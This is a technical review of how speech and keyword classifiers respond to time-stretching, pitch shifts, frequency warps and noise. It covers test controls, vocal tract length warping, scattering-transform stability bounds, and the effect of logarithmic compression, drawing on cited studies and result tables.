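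Playing a recording at 1.1 times its speed raises it by 1.65 semitones, but playing it at 0.9 times lowers it by 1.82, so an equal shift down requires a speed of 1/1.1. At 16,000 samples per second, speeding up by 10% also pushes everything above 7,273 Hz past the upper limit of the recording. Slowing down by the same factor leaves the range above 7,273 Hz empty. An /s/ has a lot of energy there, so the classifier may be reacting to the missing hiss rather than the shift. Removing everything above 7,200 Hz from all versions after processing, including the undistorted one, avoids this by giving them the same upper limit.

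*Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) tested systems that transcribe sentences on sped-up and slowed-down speech, and word errors rose in both cases. Since a speed change alters duration and frequency together, the result doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

A program can stretch a recording with overlap-add, which cuts the waveform into short overlapping pieces and spaces them further apart. For a 10% stretch, it might take a 30 ms piece every 10 ms, lay the pieces down every 11 ms and fade each into the next. The pieces themselves don't change, so pitch and formants stay where they were. But neighbouring pieces are now misaligned by 1 ms, which is half a cycle at 500 Hz, so that frequency partly cancels out. Better versions move each piece by a few milliseconds to where it best matches the one before. A sharp click can still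 repeat in quick succession, because several overlapping pieces contain it.

A phase vocoder works on the Fourier transforms of the frames instead. *The Effectiveness of Time Stretching for Enhancing Dysarthric Speech* (2022) describes the version in librosa, a widely used audio library. It interpolates linearly between the magnitudes of neighbouring frames to produce more or fewer frames, then adjusts the phases. This suits vowels better than stops. A stop's burst is sharp because its frequency components line up at one instant. Adjusting the phases loses some of that alignment and spreads the burst over the analysis window. By default, librosa's window has 2,048 samples, or 128 ms at 16,000 samples per second, which is longer than most consonants. A classifier tested with these settings may therefore lose /t/ mainly because the burst is smeared, rather than because the timing changed.

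### Pitch shift and frequency warp

A pitch shift usually combines time-stretching and frequency warping. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), the most general method stretches the recording, typically with a phase vocoder, and then resamples it to its original duration. This raises the formants as well as the pitch. To move only the formants, the program has to separate the broad shape of the spectrum from the voice's harmonics and rescale only that shape.

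Frequency warps come from attempts to compensate for differences between speakers. A shorter vocal tract has higher resonances, all raised in roughly the same proportion, so a recogniser can bring two speakers closer together by rescaling the frequency axis of one of them. Engineers call this vocal tract length normalisation. A tester can use the same formula to create the difference instead of removing it. The simplest version is linear:

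S'(f) = S(αf)

The new spectrum at f equals the old one at αf, so a formant at F moves to F/α. An α of 1.1, for example, lowers a formant from 770 to 700 Hz. Some software uses the opposite convention, and you can quickly check which one applies by warping a pure tone.

A linear warp runs off the end of the frequency range, as a speed change does. Sarkar, Dwivedi and Tan (2025), in *Vocal Tract Length Warped Features for Spoken Keyword Spotting*, use a piecewise-linear warp, which keeps the top of the range fixed:

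ψ(f) = αf, for f up to f₀

ψ(f) = αf₀ + (f − f₀)(fₘ − αf₀)/(fₘ − f₀), for f between f₀ and fₘ

If fₘ is 8,000 Hz, f₀ is 6,000 Hz and α is 1.1, the formula maps 1,000 Hz to 1,100 Hz and 6,000 Hz to 6,600 Hz, then compresses the remaining 2,000 Hz into 1,400 Hz. The choice of f₀ matters for fricatives, whose energy may lie in the compressed part. Sarkar and colleagues report an f₀ of 20 Hz and an fₘ of 85% of the maximum frequency. In their formula, these values would shift no frequency by more than 4 Hz at any α they used. They computed the features with the HTK toolkit, which takes a lower and an upper cutoff, so the two values are probably the cutoffs between which frequencies were rescaled.

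An experimenter can also warp the features instead of the recording, by moving the mel bands to change frequency or by interpolating the log-mel grid along its time axis to change duration. This avoids resynthesis artefacts, but it produces no audio to play to listeners and doesn't work for classifiers that take raw samples.

### Uneven time warps

Talkers who speak faster don't shorten every part of a word equally. To imitate this, the experimenter can let the time displacement vary over the token. Earlier, the time deformation was φ(t) = at − τ, with a constant shift τ. With a displacement that changes over time, it becomes

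φ(t) = t − τ(t)

and the local speed is 1 − τ'(t), where τ'(t) is the slope of the displacement. The size of the warp is the largest value of |τ'(t)|. It is zero for a pure shift, however far the sound moves, and 0.1 for a uniform 10% speed-up. If it stays below 1, all events keep their order. The slope is also the quantity that appears in the theory of why some representations tolerate warps.

A warp can have a large maximum slope and still shift each part of a sound only slightly. The displacement τ(t) = A sin(2πt/T) has a maximum slope of 2πA/T. With T = 300 ms and A = 5 ms, the slope reaches 0.105, but no part of the /ta/ moves by more than 5 ms and its duration doesn't change. A uniform speed-up of about the same size shortens the syllable by 27 ms. Applying the uneven warp to the waveform would also make the pitch wobble, so a test of timing alone has to apply it to the spectrogram.

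*An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Time Series Classification* (2020) describes how to generate random time warps. The method draws a smooth curve through a few knots, whose heights come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and warps the time steps according to the curve. If the curve gives the local speed, the size of the warp varies between draws with the same σ. With four independent knots and a σ of 0.1, at least one knot deviates from 1 by more than 0.1 in 78% of draws. To plot stability against warp size, it is better to rescale each random curve so that its largest deviation from 1 equals the chosen size. The survey also describes window warping, which plays one randomly placed window at half or double speed. Those changes are far too large for a test of small distortions, but smaller ones could show which part of a token the classifier is sensitive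 to.

### Controls

The basic control is to run every undistorted token through the same software at factor 1 and use the result as the reference. This reveals changes in loudness, sampling rate or padding, as well as the damage done by methods that discard the phases and estimate new ones. But overlap-add and the phase vocoder reproduce their input almost exactly at factor 1, so this control can miss artefacts that appear at other factors, even if a factor of 1.1 smears every burst. A round trip is more informative: the experimenter stretches the token by 1.1 and then by 1/1.1, which restores its duration but leaves the artefacts of two passes. If the round trip changes as many of the classifier's decisions as the single stretch does, artefacts may account for all of the apparent sensitivity.

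Stretching also moves the sound relative to the frame boundaries. A 20 ms burst may fall entirely inside one 25 ms frame, or a frame boundary may cut it. Shifting the unstretched tokens by 2, 4, 6 and 8 ms shows how many decisions depend on this alignment. If these shifts flip 4% of decisions on average and a 10% stretch flips 5%, most of the sensitivity is to position rather than duration.

Larger shifts also need a control. A 10% stretch from the start of a clip moves the end of a word from 0.9 to 0.99 seconds, so a classifier that expects words in a fixed position may fail because of the delay alone. Stretching outwards from the middle of the word halves the largest displacement.

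Many command-word classifiers accept exactly one second of sound. A 0.8-second word stretched by a factor of 1.3 lasts 1.04 seconds, so the window cuts off the last 40 ms, which may include a final consonant. The loss is larger if the program stretches the whole clip. A word that ran from 0.15 to 0.95 seconds then runs from 0.195 to 1.235 seconds and loses its last 235 ms. Long words lose more than short ones, so they seem more sensitive to stretching.

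Compression has the opposite problem, because it leaves space that the program has to fill. Background noise from the same clip is a better filler than zeros. After the logarithm, a band of zeros takes an extremely low value that no real recording produces, and the classifier may react to that. It also helps to test unstretched copies that have been cropped and padded in the same way. Some classifiers resize every spectrogram to a fixed width, which undoes a uniform stretch unless the program has first cut or padded the sound to its original length.

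### What is different about short sounds

Stretching a 30 ms burst by 10% adds 3 ms, and stretching it by 30% adds 9 ms. Both are less than one 10 ms frame step, so the frames that contain the burst hardly change. Later parts of the syllable move further. A 10% stretch moves the end of a 300 ms /ta/ by 30 ms, or three frames. In a test of consonant-vowel syllables, a small uniform stretch therefore mainly changes the length of the vowel and the spacing between parts of the syllable.

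The time between two events in a speech sound can decide which consonant it is. Voice onset time is the delay between the release of a stop and the start of vocal fold vibration. In English it is typically around 15 ms for /d/ and 70 ms for /t/ at the start of a stressed syllable, and listeners switch from one to the other at roughly 35 ms. Compressing a typical /ta/ to 90% of its duration leaves a voice onset time of 63 ms, which is still clearly /t/, while compressing it to half brings it to the boundary with /da/. A hurried /ta/ with a voice onset time of 38 ms crosses the boundary at 90%. Listeners also allow for speaking rate, so the boundary moves when the whole syllable gets shorter. Vowel length matters too. The vowel in "bead" is longer than the one in "beat", and in languages such as Finnish, length alone distinguishes many words.

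Frequency warping can change one vowel into another, but multiplying every frequency by the same factor is less likely to do so than one speaker's formants suggest. In American English, the two lowest formants average about 390 and 1,990 Hz in a man's "bit", 530 and 1,840 Hz in his "bet", and 530 and 2,730 Hz in a child's "bit". Raising both formants of the man's "bit" by 36% gives 530 and 2,710 Hz. The lowest formant matches his "bet", but the pair matches the child's "bit". Which vowel a listener hears may then depend on the pitch, which rises if the recording is sped up but not if only the formants are shifted. Adding 140 Hz to every frequency instead gives 530 and 2,130 Hz, which is much closer to "bet". A fixed shift is therefore more likely to change the vowel than a rescaling that moves the lowest formant by the same amount.

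### Finding the range in which the label holds

The most direct way to find the range of factors over which a label stays correct is to test listeners. They hear tokens of each class at every factor, including 1, in random order, and choose from the same list of classes as the classifier. The label is valid up to the factor at which their recall for that class begins to fall. With 200 answers per class and factor and a recall near 95%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for each recall and 2.2 for the difference between two, so the test can just detect a fall of 5 points. Each class needs its own range. For example, you can probably stretch an /s/ more than a /t/ without changing its label, because an /s/ has no voice onset time to preserve.

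Natural variation between talkers gives an easier estimate of how much warping is safe. Sarkar and colleagues put the usual range of the warp factor α at 0.80 to 1.20, or about 3.9 semitones one way and 3.2 the other. That range describes differences between people, so it isn't safe for every token. If a child's formants are already among the highest in the corpus, raising them by 20% produces a voice that no talker has. It is better to check that the warped formants, or the stretched duration, still lie within the range found in undistorted tokens of the same class.

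*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026), a study of how programs score the quality of generated audio, sets similar limits. It treats pitch shifts of up to 2 semitones and stretches of 0.9 and 1.1 as variation within a class, and pitch shifts of 4 or 8 semitones and formant shifts of 1.3 or 1.4 as a change of class. A 10% speed change shifts pitch by 1.65 semitones, which is within the 2-semitone limit. These limits were design choices for audio of all kinds, not the results of a listening test with speech sounds.

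### Time warps in recognisers and listeners

Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, tested four neural networks that transcribe sentences, all trained on audiobook recordings. The tests covered 40 factors, from compressing speech to a quarter of its duration to stretching it to four times its duration, with the pitch unchanged. The networks got about 80% of words right without distortion. Errors rose with both compression and stretching, but faster with compression. Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry in human listeners, who cope with factors of up to 3 or 4.

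This similarity is weak evidence that networks and listeners process speech in the same way. Any system that learned from speech at normal speed will probably do best at that speed, so errors should rise when speech is faster or slower. The asymmetry is more interesting, but compression also leaves fewer frames per sound, which would hurt many kinds of recogniser. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may reflect where the information lies in the signal. They also compared the shapes of the curves by eye and did not measure how well they matched.

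A second experiment showed a clearer difference between human listeners and the networks. Adolfi and colleagues compressed speech and then inserted short silences to restore its original overall timing. In earlier studies, listeners understood heavily compressed speech much better with these silences, and best when they made up for the lost time. All four networks got steadily worse as the silences got longer. Adolfi and colleagues argue that more training or larger networks would not fix this, but they didn't train any network on speech with inserted silences.

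In *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) compared speech recognisers with human listeners on a set of standard hearing tests. All the systems differed from people in how well they tolerated spectral changes and in how they used the fast oscillations within each frequency band and the regular repetition of the voice. The more recent and accurate systems tended to be more like the listeners.

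Recognisers have since improved, at least in noise. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* reports that modern systems trained on millions of hours of recordings perform between a person with normal hearing and one with a mild impairment. That comparison doesn't show whether the gap with human listeners has also narrowed for stretched speech or speech with inserted silences, because it covers only noise. In the benchmark by Shah and colleagues, Whisper was the most robust system on average, but the average covers so many distortions that it is a poor guide to robustness to changes in tempo, speed or pitch alone.

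All of these systems transcribe sentences or words in context, whereas Jacques, Tiganj and colleagues (2021), in *A deep convolutional neural network that is invariant to time rescaling*, tested isolated digits. They trained two networks at one speed and changed only the tempo of the test recordings. One was an ordinary convolutional network with 171,000 weights. The other had 71,000 weights and stored its recent input on a logarithmic time axis, where a change of speed becomes a shift, because log(at) = log(a) + log(t). Only the second network generalised to speeds it had not trained on. In a simpler test with Morse code, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to chance after even a small change of speed. That result exaggerates the danger for speech, because Morse symbols differ only in their timing, while the spectrum also helps identify a spoken word.

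### Four distortions on the same networks

Tran and colleagues tested the same kinds of network on recordings altered by white noise, pitch shifts, time shifts and time-stretches, each at six levels. Besides the voice-disorder task, the networks had to identify the emotion in 2,800 recordings of two women saying 200 words in seven emotional tones, so these results concern tone of voice, not speech sounds. The table gives the corruption error of the three versions with a simulated quantum layer, relative to the ordinary network.

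| Distortion | Strongest level | Emotion | Voice disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | SNR of 12 dB | 1.40–1.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Pitch shift | 0.3 semitones | 0.79–0.89 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Time shift | 15% of the recording | 0.78–0.86 | 0.95–1.01 |
| Time-stretch | Factor of 1.3 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.93–0.97 |

When classifying emotions, the quantum versions did clearly worse than the ordinary network in noise but better under the other three distortions, so a test with noise alone would have given the wrong ranking for those three. The comparison somewhat favours the quantum versions, because Tran and colleagues report each at its best circuit depth, which often differed between distortions, and they seem to have chosen the depths using the distorted test recordings. They did not adjust the ordinary network in this way.

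For every distortion in the table except noise, Tran and colleagues drew a random amount for each recording from a normal distribution, and the level sets its standard deviation. At the strongest stretch level, about a third of recordings change by more than a factor of 1.3, and half change by less than a factor of 1.2. The accuracy at that level is therefore an average over mild and severe stretches, not the accuracy at 1.3. Plotting a stability curve requires applying the same factor to every token at each level.

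Time shifts lowered accuracy the most, by 20% to 50%. Much of this is probably because the networks' last layers have separate weights for each position in time, so what they learn about a sound at one moment doesn't carry over to another. Stretching also moves the sound. A 10% stretch anchored at the start shifts the end of a recording by 10% of its length, which is within the range of the time-shift test, so some of the loss under stretching may come from this shift.

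The pitch shifts were tiny, yet at the strongest level the ordinary network recognised only 69.7% of happy recordings, and one of the quantum versions 78.1%. A shift of 0.3 semitones changes frequencies by 1.7%, well under a third of the spacing between the networks' 40 mel bands. Artefacts of the pitch shifter may have contributed, which could be tested by shifting recordings and then shifting them back. Another likely cause is that the same two women supplied both the training and the test recordings, so the networks could rely on fine details of pitch and resonance that would be useless with other talkers.

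The order in which the networks lost emotions depended on the distortion. In the strongest noise, recognition of neutral speech fell from 99.9% to 28.5% in the ordinary network and 5.5% in the quantum version, and both mostly mistook it for sadness. Pitch shifts hurt recognition of happy speech most. Fear seemed the most robust to time shifts, at 89.8% and 80%, partly because both networks tended to label any cropped recording as fear.

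### Command words

Recent tests on command words only partly answer this question. Sarkar and colleagues tested a network on 11,005 clips of 35 words, applying one frequency warp factor at a time, from 0.80 to 1.20. Accuracy was highest with no warping (1.00) and fell on both sides. The network had trained on all of these warps, so the results don't show how a classifier trained without warping would do. Its last round of training used only unwarped speech, which may partly explain the peak at 1.00.

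Sun and Gao (2026), in *CircleMatch*, tested time compression on a very small network that compares each frame with five learned patterns per word. They compressed the log-mel grid of one "yes" to 80% of its length, and the moments at which the five patterns matched best moved closer together and largely kept their order. When they shifted the same clip by 20 frames, the matches moved with it. A tolerant classifier should behave this way, but this is one recording of one word, and they did not measure accuracy under either change. Godavarti (2026), in *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting*, reports up to 97.3% accuracy on undistorted commands and lists pitch shifts among the tests still to do.

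### Can noise and warping share one scale?

Comparing a classifier's sensitivity to stretching with its sensitivity to noise requires a common unit. The size of the change in the waveform doesn't work because it can be large even when a listener would hear no difference. For example, shifting a 500 Hz tone by 1 ms turns every peak into a trough, so the difference between the two versions has twice the amplitude of the tone. Treated as noise, that difference gives an SNR of −6 dB.

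Shah and colleagues use predicted sound quality, which works across many distortions but does not measure intelligibility. Phase vocoder artefacts may lower the predicted quality without obscuring any words, and a clean recording at double speed may score well even though its consonants are hard to recognise.

Listeners' errors are a better basis for comparing sensitivity to noise and time-stretch. The experimenter finds the noise level and the stretch factor that each lower listeners' recall by the same amount, say 5 points, and compares how much recall the classifier loses at those two settings. The match holds only for the classes and type of noise tested. The method also doesn't work for warps small enough to leave the label correct, because listeners lose almost no recall under them, and the only equivalent noise is too weak to affect listeners much.

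Numbered severity levels don't make different kinds of distortion comparable. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, time shifts did the most damage partly because the researchers tested time shifts of up to 15% of a recording but pitch shifts of only a fraction of a semitone. Pitch shifts of 2 semitones might have changed the order. Plotting separate curves in decibels, semitones and duration ratios avoids this problem, and is enough to show whether /t/ fails at a milder stretch than /s/, or whether one network does better than another under stretching but worse in noise.

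## Why do some sound representations tolerate small distortions better than others?

A representation tolerates a distortion if it averages over the differences the distortion causes. Wide frequency bands reduce the effect of small shifts in frequency, and long windows do the same for small shifts in time, but both also discard detail that may distinguish speech sounds. Noise causes a different problem, largely because most features apply a logarithm after the averaging.

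### The stability condition for warps

Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, call a representation Φ stable to time warps if there is a constant C such that

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_τ)‖ ≤ C · sup|τ'(t)| · ‖x‖

for every sound x and every warp whose slope stays below 1. The warped sound is x_τ(t) = x(t − τ(t)), and sup|τ'(t)| is the largest slope of the displacement, the measure of warp size from the previous section. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It allows a 1% warp to change the representation by at most 0.01C times the norm of the sound, and a 2% warp by at most twice that, so a smaller C means a more stable representation. For a pure shift the right-hand side is zero. Real representations meet that part only approximately, for shifts much shorter than their averaging window.

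A uniform warp of the waveform is a speed change, so it scales the frequencies as well as the duration, whereas a time-stretch changes only the duration. How well a representation tolerates the warp therefore depends heavily on its frequency resolution.

This condition is stricter for warps than the one in the first section, which compared the change in the representation with the change in the waveform. A 1 ms shift can change the waveform a lot, as with the 500 Hz tone in the previous section, so the earlier condition would also allow a large change in the representation, while the warp condition allows almost none.

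### Why a spectrogram fails the condition

A spectrogram with a 25 ms window can separate frequencies that are about 40 Hz apart (1/0.025). Playing a recording 1% slower lowers a 400 Hz component by 4 Hz, which hardly changes the spectrogram, but it lowers a 4,000 Hz component by 40 Hz, which moves much of that component's energy into neighbouring frequency bins.

Voiced sounds show the effect clearly because their energy lies in evenly spaced harmonics. A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz has its 33rd harmonic at 3,960 Hz. A speed change of 1.5%, about a quarter of a semitone, moves this harmonic by 59 Hz, about half the distance to the next one. The peaks of the altered sound there lie where the original had troughs, although a listener would notice little difference.

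With a Hann window, a common window shape, moving a tone by 40 Hz changes its spectrogram by about 0.8 times its norm. A 1% speed change moves a 4,000 Hz tone that far, so C has to be at least 80. At 8,000 Hz, a 0.5% change is enough, so C has to be at least 160. The required C keeps growing with frequency, so no single value works for all sounds. Digital recordings have an upper frequency limit, which keeps C finite, but a value of 160 guarantees very little. A longer window raises the required C because it separates frequencies more finely. With a 100 ms window, C has to be about 650 at 8,000 Hz.

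### What mel filters restore and what they discard

Mel filters solve this problem by widening with frequency. At high frequencies, a filter centred on λ is about λ/Q wide, where Q is roughly the number of filters per octave. With Q = 8, the filter at 4,000 Hz is 500 Hz wide, so a 1% warp, which shifts a component there by 40 Hz, moves it by 8% of the filter's width. At 2,000 Hz the shift is 20 Hz and the width is 250 Hz, so the ratio is the same. The relative error after averaging is therefore about Q times the size of the warp throughout this range, and C is proportional to Q. At low frequencies the filters stop narrowing, and the shifts are small.

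The number of filters affects stability. With 80 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring bands near 4,000 Hz are 146 Hz apart, and a 1% speed change moves a component there by 27% of that spacing. With 40 bands, the same change moves it by 14% of the spacing. Two classifiers that both take log-mel values may therefore tolerate small distortions differently even before training.

Averaging over a band removes the exact positions of the harmonics within it. It also removes timing, for a less obvious reason. Andén and Mallat show that the energy in a mel band is nearly equal to

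|x ⋆ ψ|² ⋆ |φ|²

where ψ is a filter that passes only that band, φ is the window and ⋆ is convolution. In words, the program could get almost the same number by filtering the sound, squaring the result and averaging it over the window. Any variation faster than the window disappears. If two sounds have the same average energy in each band, the mel values cannot show that the energy of one arrived in a sharp burst and that of the other evenly.

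Averaging over short windows loses little detail. Andén and Mallat filtered TIMIT sentences into frequency bands, took the magnitude in each band and averaged it. This kept 94.5% of the energy with a 23 ms window, 68.0% at 93 ms and 34.9% at 370 ms. Ordinary features use windows of about 25 ms to keep this detail, though such short windows don't tolerate larger shifts in time.

### Recovering the detail with a second layer

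The scattering transform can use longer windows because it also measures the detail that averaging removes. It first passes the sound through wavelets, which are short oscillating filters whose bandwidths are proportional to their center frequencies. The magnitude of each output is an envelope that shows how the strength of that frequency band rises and falls. Averaging these envelopes over the window gives first-layer values that closely resemble mel values.

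The transform then passes each unaveraged envelope through a second set of wavelets, takes the magnitude again and only then averages:

S₂ = | |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ

The second layer records how strongly each frequency band fluctuates at each rate. In Andén and Mallat's synthetic examples, a gradual attack gives large values only at slow rates, while a sharp one also gives them at fast rates. On TIMIT, this layer captured 4.8% of the energy with a 23 ms window and 53.3% with a 370 ms window. An ordinary Fourier analysis of the bands' envelopes would recover the same information but would again be unstable under warping, because warping the sound also warps its envelopes.

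These filters don't need training. Andén and Mallat use eight wavelets per octave in the first layer and usually one in the second. In their formula, C is C₀ times the largest number of wavelets per octave in any layer, and C₀ is about 2 in numerical experiments. With eight wavelets per octave, C is about 16, a tenth of the value required for a spectrogram of a tone at 8,000 Hz.

Even this bound is useful only for small warps. Scattering values are almost all positive and hold no more energy than the sound, so the representations of two equally strong sounds can differ by at most about 1.41‖x‖. With C = 16, the bound reaches that limit at a warp of about 9%, so it adds no guarantee for the 10% speed changes used in many tests, although the actual change may still be moderate. The displacement must also be short compared with the window. Slowing a 300 ms syllable by 1% moves its end by 3 ms,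 a small fraction of a 32 ms window, but slowing it by 10% moves its end by 30 ms, nearly the whole window.

The warp has to be smooth as well. According to *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026), recent proofs show that stability holds if the slope of the displacement varies smoothly enough, and fails for sufficiently rough displacements. Software that cuts out or repeats a few milliseconds of a burst makes the displacement jump, so the theory does not guarantee stability under that kind of artefact.

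Dividing the second-layer values by the first-layer values nearly cancels the effect of a fixed filter, such as a microphone or telephone line, provided that this effect is about constant within each band.

### Tolerance to frequency shifts

On a logarithmic frequency axis, multiplying all frequencies by 1.1 shifts the whole pattern by log(1.1), so a representation can treat frequency scaling like a shift in time. MFCCs do this to some extent, because dropping the higher coefficients smooths the log spectrum along the frequency axis. This smoothing makes small shifts matter less, but it also blurs neighbouring formants.

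Andén and Mallat instead apply wavelets along log-frequency, so that differences between neighbouring bands survive smoothing. In their speech experiments, they leave out the final averaging and let the classifier learn how much to average. This matters because pairs of sounds differ in how much shifting they tolerate. For example, /s/ and /sh/ differ largely in the frequency of their hiss, so a representation that ignored every shift in log-frequency would make them hard to tell apart.

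### The TIMIT results

Andén and Mallat tested these representations on phone segments from TIMIT. They took 192 ms of sound centred on each segment, added the logarithm of the segment's duration and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by as wide a gap as possible. They scored it on 39 classes in 192 test sentences.

| Representation | Window | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
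| MFCCs | 23 ms | 18.5% |
| MFCCs | 740 ms | 60.5% |
| Scattering, one layer | 32 ms | 19.0% |
| Scattering, two layers | 32 ms | 17.3% |
| Scattering, three layers | 32 ms | 18.1% |
| Two layers, plus scattering along log-frequency | 32 ms | 16.6% |
| The same, with both 1 and 8 wavelets per octave | 32 ms | 15.9% |

The best earlier result was 16.7%. If the test set has about 38 segments per sentence, as the training set does, it has about 7,300 segments in total, which gives each error rate a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The drop from 18.5% to 15.9% is clearly real, but the difference between 16.6% and 16.7% is smaller than the standard error.

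One layer of scattering did about as well as MFCCs, as expected if the two are nearly equivalent. Both already tolerate small warps. The improvement came from adding detail without losing that tolerance, and the detail matters more in long windows. With a 740 ms window, adding the second layer cut the error rate in recognising musical genres from 19.1% to 10.7%. Andén and Mallat added no warps or noise to the TIMIT segments, so the table shows which representation works best under natural variation between talkers and measures stability only indirectly.

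*Joint Time-Frequency Scattering for Audio Classification* (Andén, Lostanlen and Mallat, 2015) describes a transform that lowered the error to 15.8%. Its second layer applies two-dimensional wavelets to the first layer's output, treating it as an image with time on one axis and log-frequency on the other. It can therefore detect formants that rise or fall, as they do at the onset of many consonants, whereas the earlier transform analysed each frequency band separately. A later version, described in *Joint Time-Frequency Scattering* (Andén, Lostanlen and Mallat, 2018), reached 15.7%, compared with 18.3% for MFCCs.

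By then learned networks had lower error rates. The 2018 paper cites a convolutional network with an error rate of 11.9%, though that network labelled all the segments of a sentence together and could use the context. Scattering now mostly supplements learned features, as in *WaveScat* (2026), which combines the two to detect synthetic speech.

### Learned front ends

A front end is the part of a recogniser that turns the waveform into features. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds: small filter banks that replace the mel filters and learn with the rest of the network, front ends that keep adjusting to the incoming sound, and large models such as WavLM and HuBERT that learn from recordings before being trained for a particular task.

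*A Deep Variational Convolutional Neural Network for Robust Speech Recognition* (Oglic, Cvetkovic and Sollich, 2019) argues that fixed features may discard information a recogniser needs in noise. Log-mel values and MFCCs shrink the signal by a factor of more than 150 in one step. The paper's network instead learns the centre and width of each filter and shrinks the signal by a factor of 3 at a time. The paper also notes that such a network satisfies a Lipschitz condition if its weights are bounded, because its other operations never increase the distance between two inputs. But bounded weights alone do not ensure a useful degree of stability, because the Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the whole network can increase it up to 1,024 times.

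Recent measurements of learned features mostly test the effect of noise. Many speech systems now convert sound into a sequence of discrete labels, and researchers count the labels they must change, insert or delete to turn the noisy sequence into the clean one. *StableToken* (2025) reports this count as a percentage, which averages 10.17% for its own system, 16.48% for the best earlier system trained without transcripts and 26.17% for the best earlier system trained with them. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) reports about half as many label changes as its baselines under the same kinds of noise.

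These percentages measure only stability, which a system could achieve by giving every sound the same label. StableToken doesn't do that, since it uses more labels than competing systems and a second program can rebuild good-quality speech from them. But one consonant's label could still change nearly every time, even when the average is low.

*BEST-STD2.0* (2025) also checks whether the labels carry the right information, by comparing the labels for the same term spoken by two people. Below 5 dB, the overlap fell sharply for the older systems, including one built on WavLM, but stayed high for the new one, which was trained with added noise. So large-scale learning doesn't guarantee stable features in strong noise. None of these three tests covers stretching or frequency warping.

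### What the logarithm does to noise

Before any logarithm, scattering is safe against noise in a precise sense. Andén and Mallat prove that

‖S(x) − S(x')‖ ≤ ‖x − x'‖

so adding noise never changes the representation by more than the noise itself. This is the stability condition from the first section with L = 1. In their TIMIT experiments, however, they take the logarithm of normalised scattering values, as MFCCs do with mel values, and the guarantee doesn't carry over.

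The derivative of log E is 1/E, so a small amount of added energy changes the logarithm in inverse proportion to the energy already present. If speech has an energy of 1 in a quiet band and 1,000 in a loud one, and noise adds an energy of 1 to both, the natural logarithm rises by 0.69 in the quiet band and by 0.001 in the loud one, nearly 700 times less. As E approaches zero, 1/E grows without limit, so no constant L can bound the ratio of the change in a plain logarithm to the change in energy.

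The noise also reduces the contrast between the bands, which a classifier may need to identify the sound. The next table compares the logarithm with the cube root, which compresses energies less strongly.

| Noise energy in each band | Difference between the logarithms | Difference between the cube roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.91 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 6.22 | 8.74 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 5.67 |

At a noise energy of 100, the logarithm loses 65% of the contrast and the cube root loses 37%, even though the noise in the loud band is still 10 dB below the speech. Noise does the most damage where speech is weak, such as in the near silence before the release of a /t/ or between the formants of a vowel.

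Without compression, the difference between the energies stays at 999 whatever the noise, but the loudest bands dominate every comparison and the classifier learns little from the quiet ones. Uncompressed energies also lack the logarithm's tolerance to changes in loudness. A common compromise is to add a constant c to the energy before taking the logarithm, which limits the derivative to 1/(E + c). With c = 100, the quiet band in the example rises by only 0.01 instead of 0.69. But real speech at that level also barely changes the value, and the result again depends on the loudness of the recording.

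Other systems make the compression depend on the sound. Per-channel energy normalisation suppresses steady noise by dividing the energy in each band by its recent average before compressing it. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) adds a small network that continually adjusts the compression based on the incoming sound.

### Seventeen pipelines in noise

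Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues, in *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task (II)*, compared 17 ways of computing speech features without training a classifier. They used 1,709 recordings of consonant-vowel syllables that three men and three women spoke within a carrier sentence. In each trial, a program compared three syllables, A, B and X. A and B came from one talker and differed in a single speech sound, while X came from another talker and matched either A or B. The program aligned the syllables in time, then chose whichever of A and B was closer to X in the features under test. Random guessing would give a 50% error rate.

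The experiments added car noise, babble and white noise at seven levels from −20 to 20 dB, with the level calculated only over the syllable. They also filtered the recordings to emphasise low or high frequencies, either in all three syllables or on only one side of the comparison. The table gives error rates for seven of the pipelines.

| Features | Quiet | Noise, average | Filter on all three | Filter on one side |
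|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel energies | 25.9% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 43.0% |
| Cube root of mel energies | 22.1% | 32.8% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Mel energies without slow changes (RASTA) | 27.0% | 33.5% | 27.6% | 28.8% |
| Smoothing over time (FDLP) | 28.6% | 33.0% | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| Cube root, smoothing over frequency | 20.6% | 31.0% | 28.3% | 42.7% |
| Cube root, smoothing over time | 23.4% | 31.0% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
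| Adaptive compression, smoothing over time | 39.8% | 37.2% | 38.8% | 39.5% |

Cube-root compression did better than plain mel energies both in quiet and on average in noise, so compression can help even though it magnifies noise in quiet bands. It probably helps because comparisons of uncompressed energies depend almost entirely on the loudest bands. Schatz and colleagues did not test the logarithm, so their results don't show how much its steeper compression hurts performance.

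No pipeline was best at every noise level. Smoothing over time did worse than plain mel energies in quiet but was by far the best of the smoothing methods in strong noise. The cube root did very well in weak noise but fell behind RASTA in strong noise. Averaging over the seven noise levels hides these changes in ranking. It also makes the pipelines look more alike than they are, because most of them were probably close to chance accuracy at −20 dB.

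Tolerance to noise didn't guarantee tolerance to filtering. The two best pipelines tied in noise, with error rates of 31.0%. But when the filter affected only one side of the comparison, the error rate was 42.7% with smoothing over frequency and 24.2% with smoothing over time. A fixed filter multiplies each band by a constant, which can be undone by methods that remove or discount constant factors within a band, but not by smoothing across bands.

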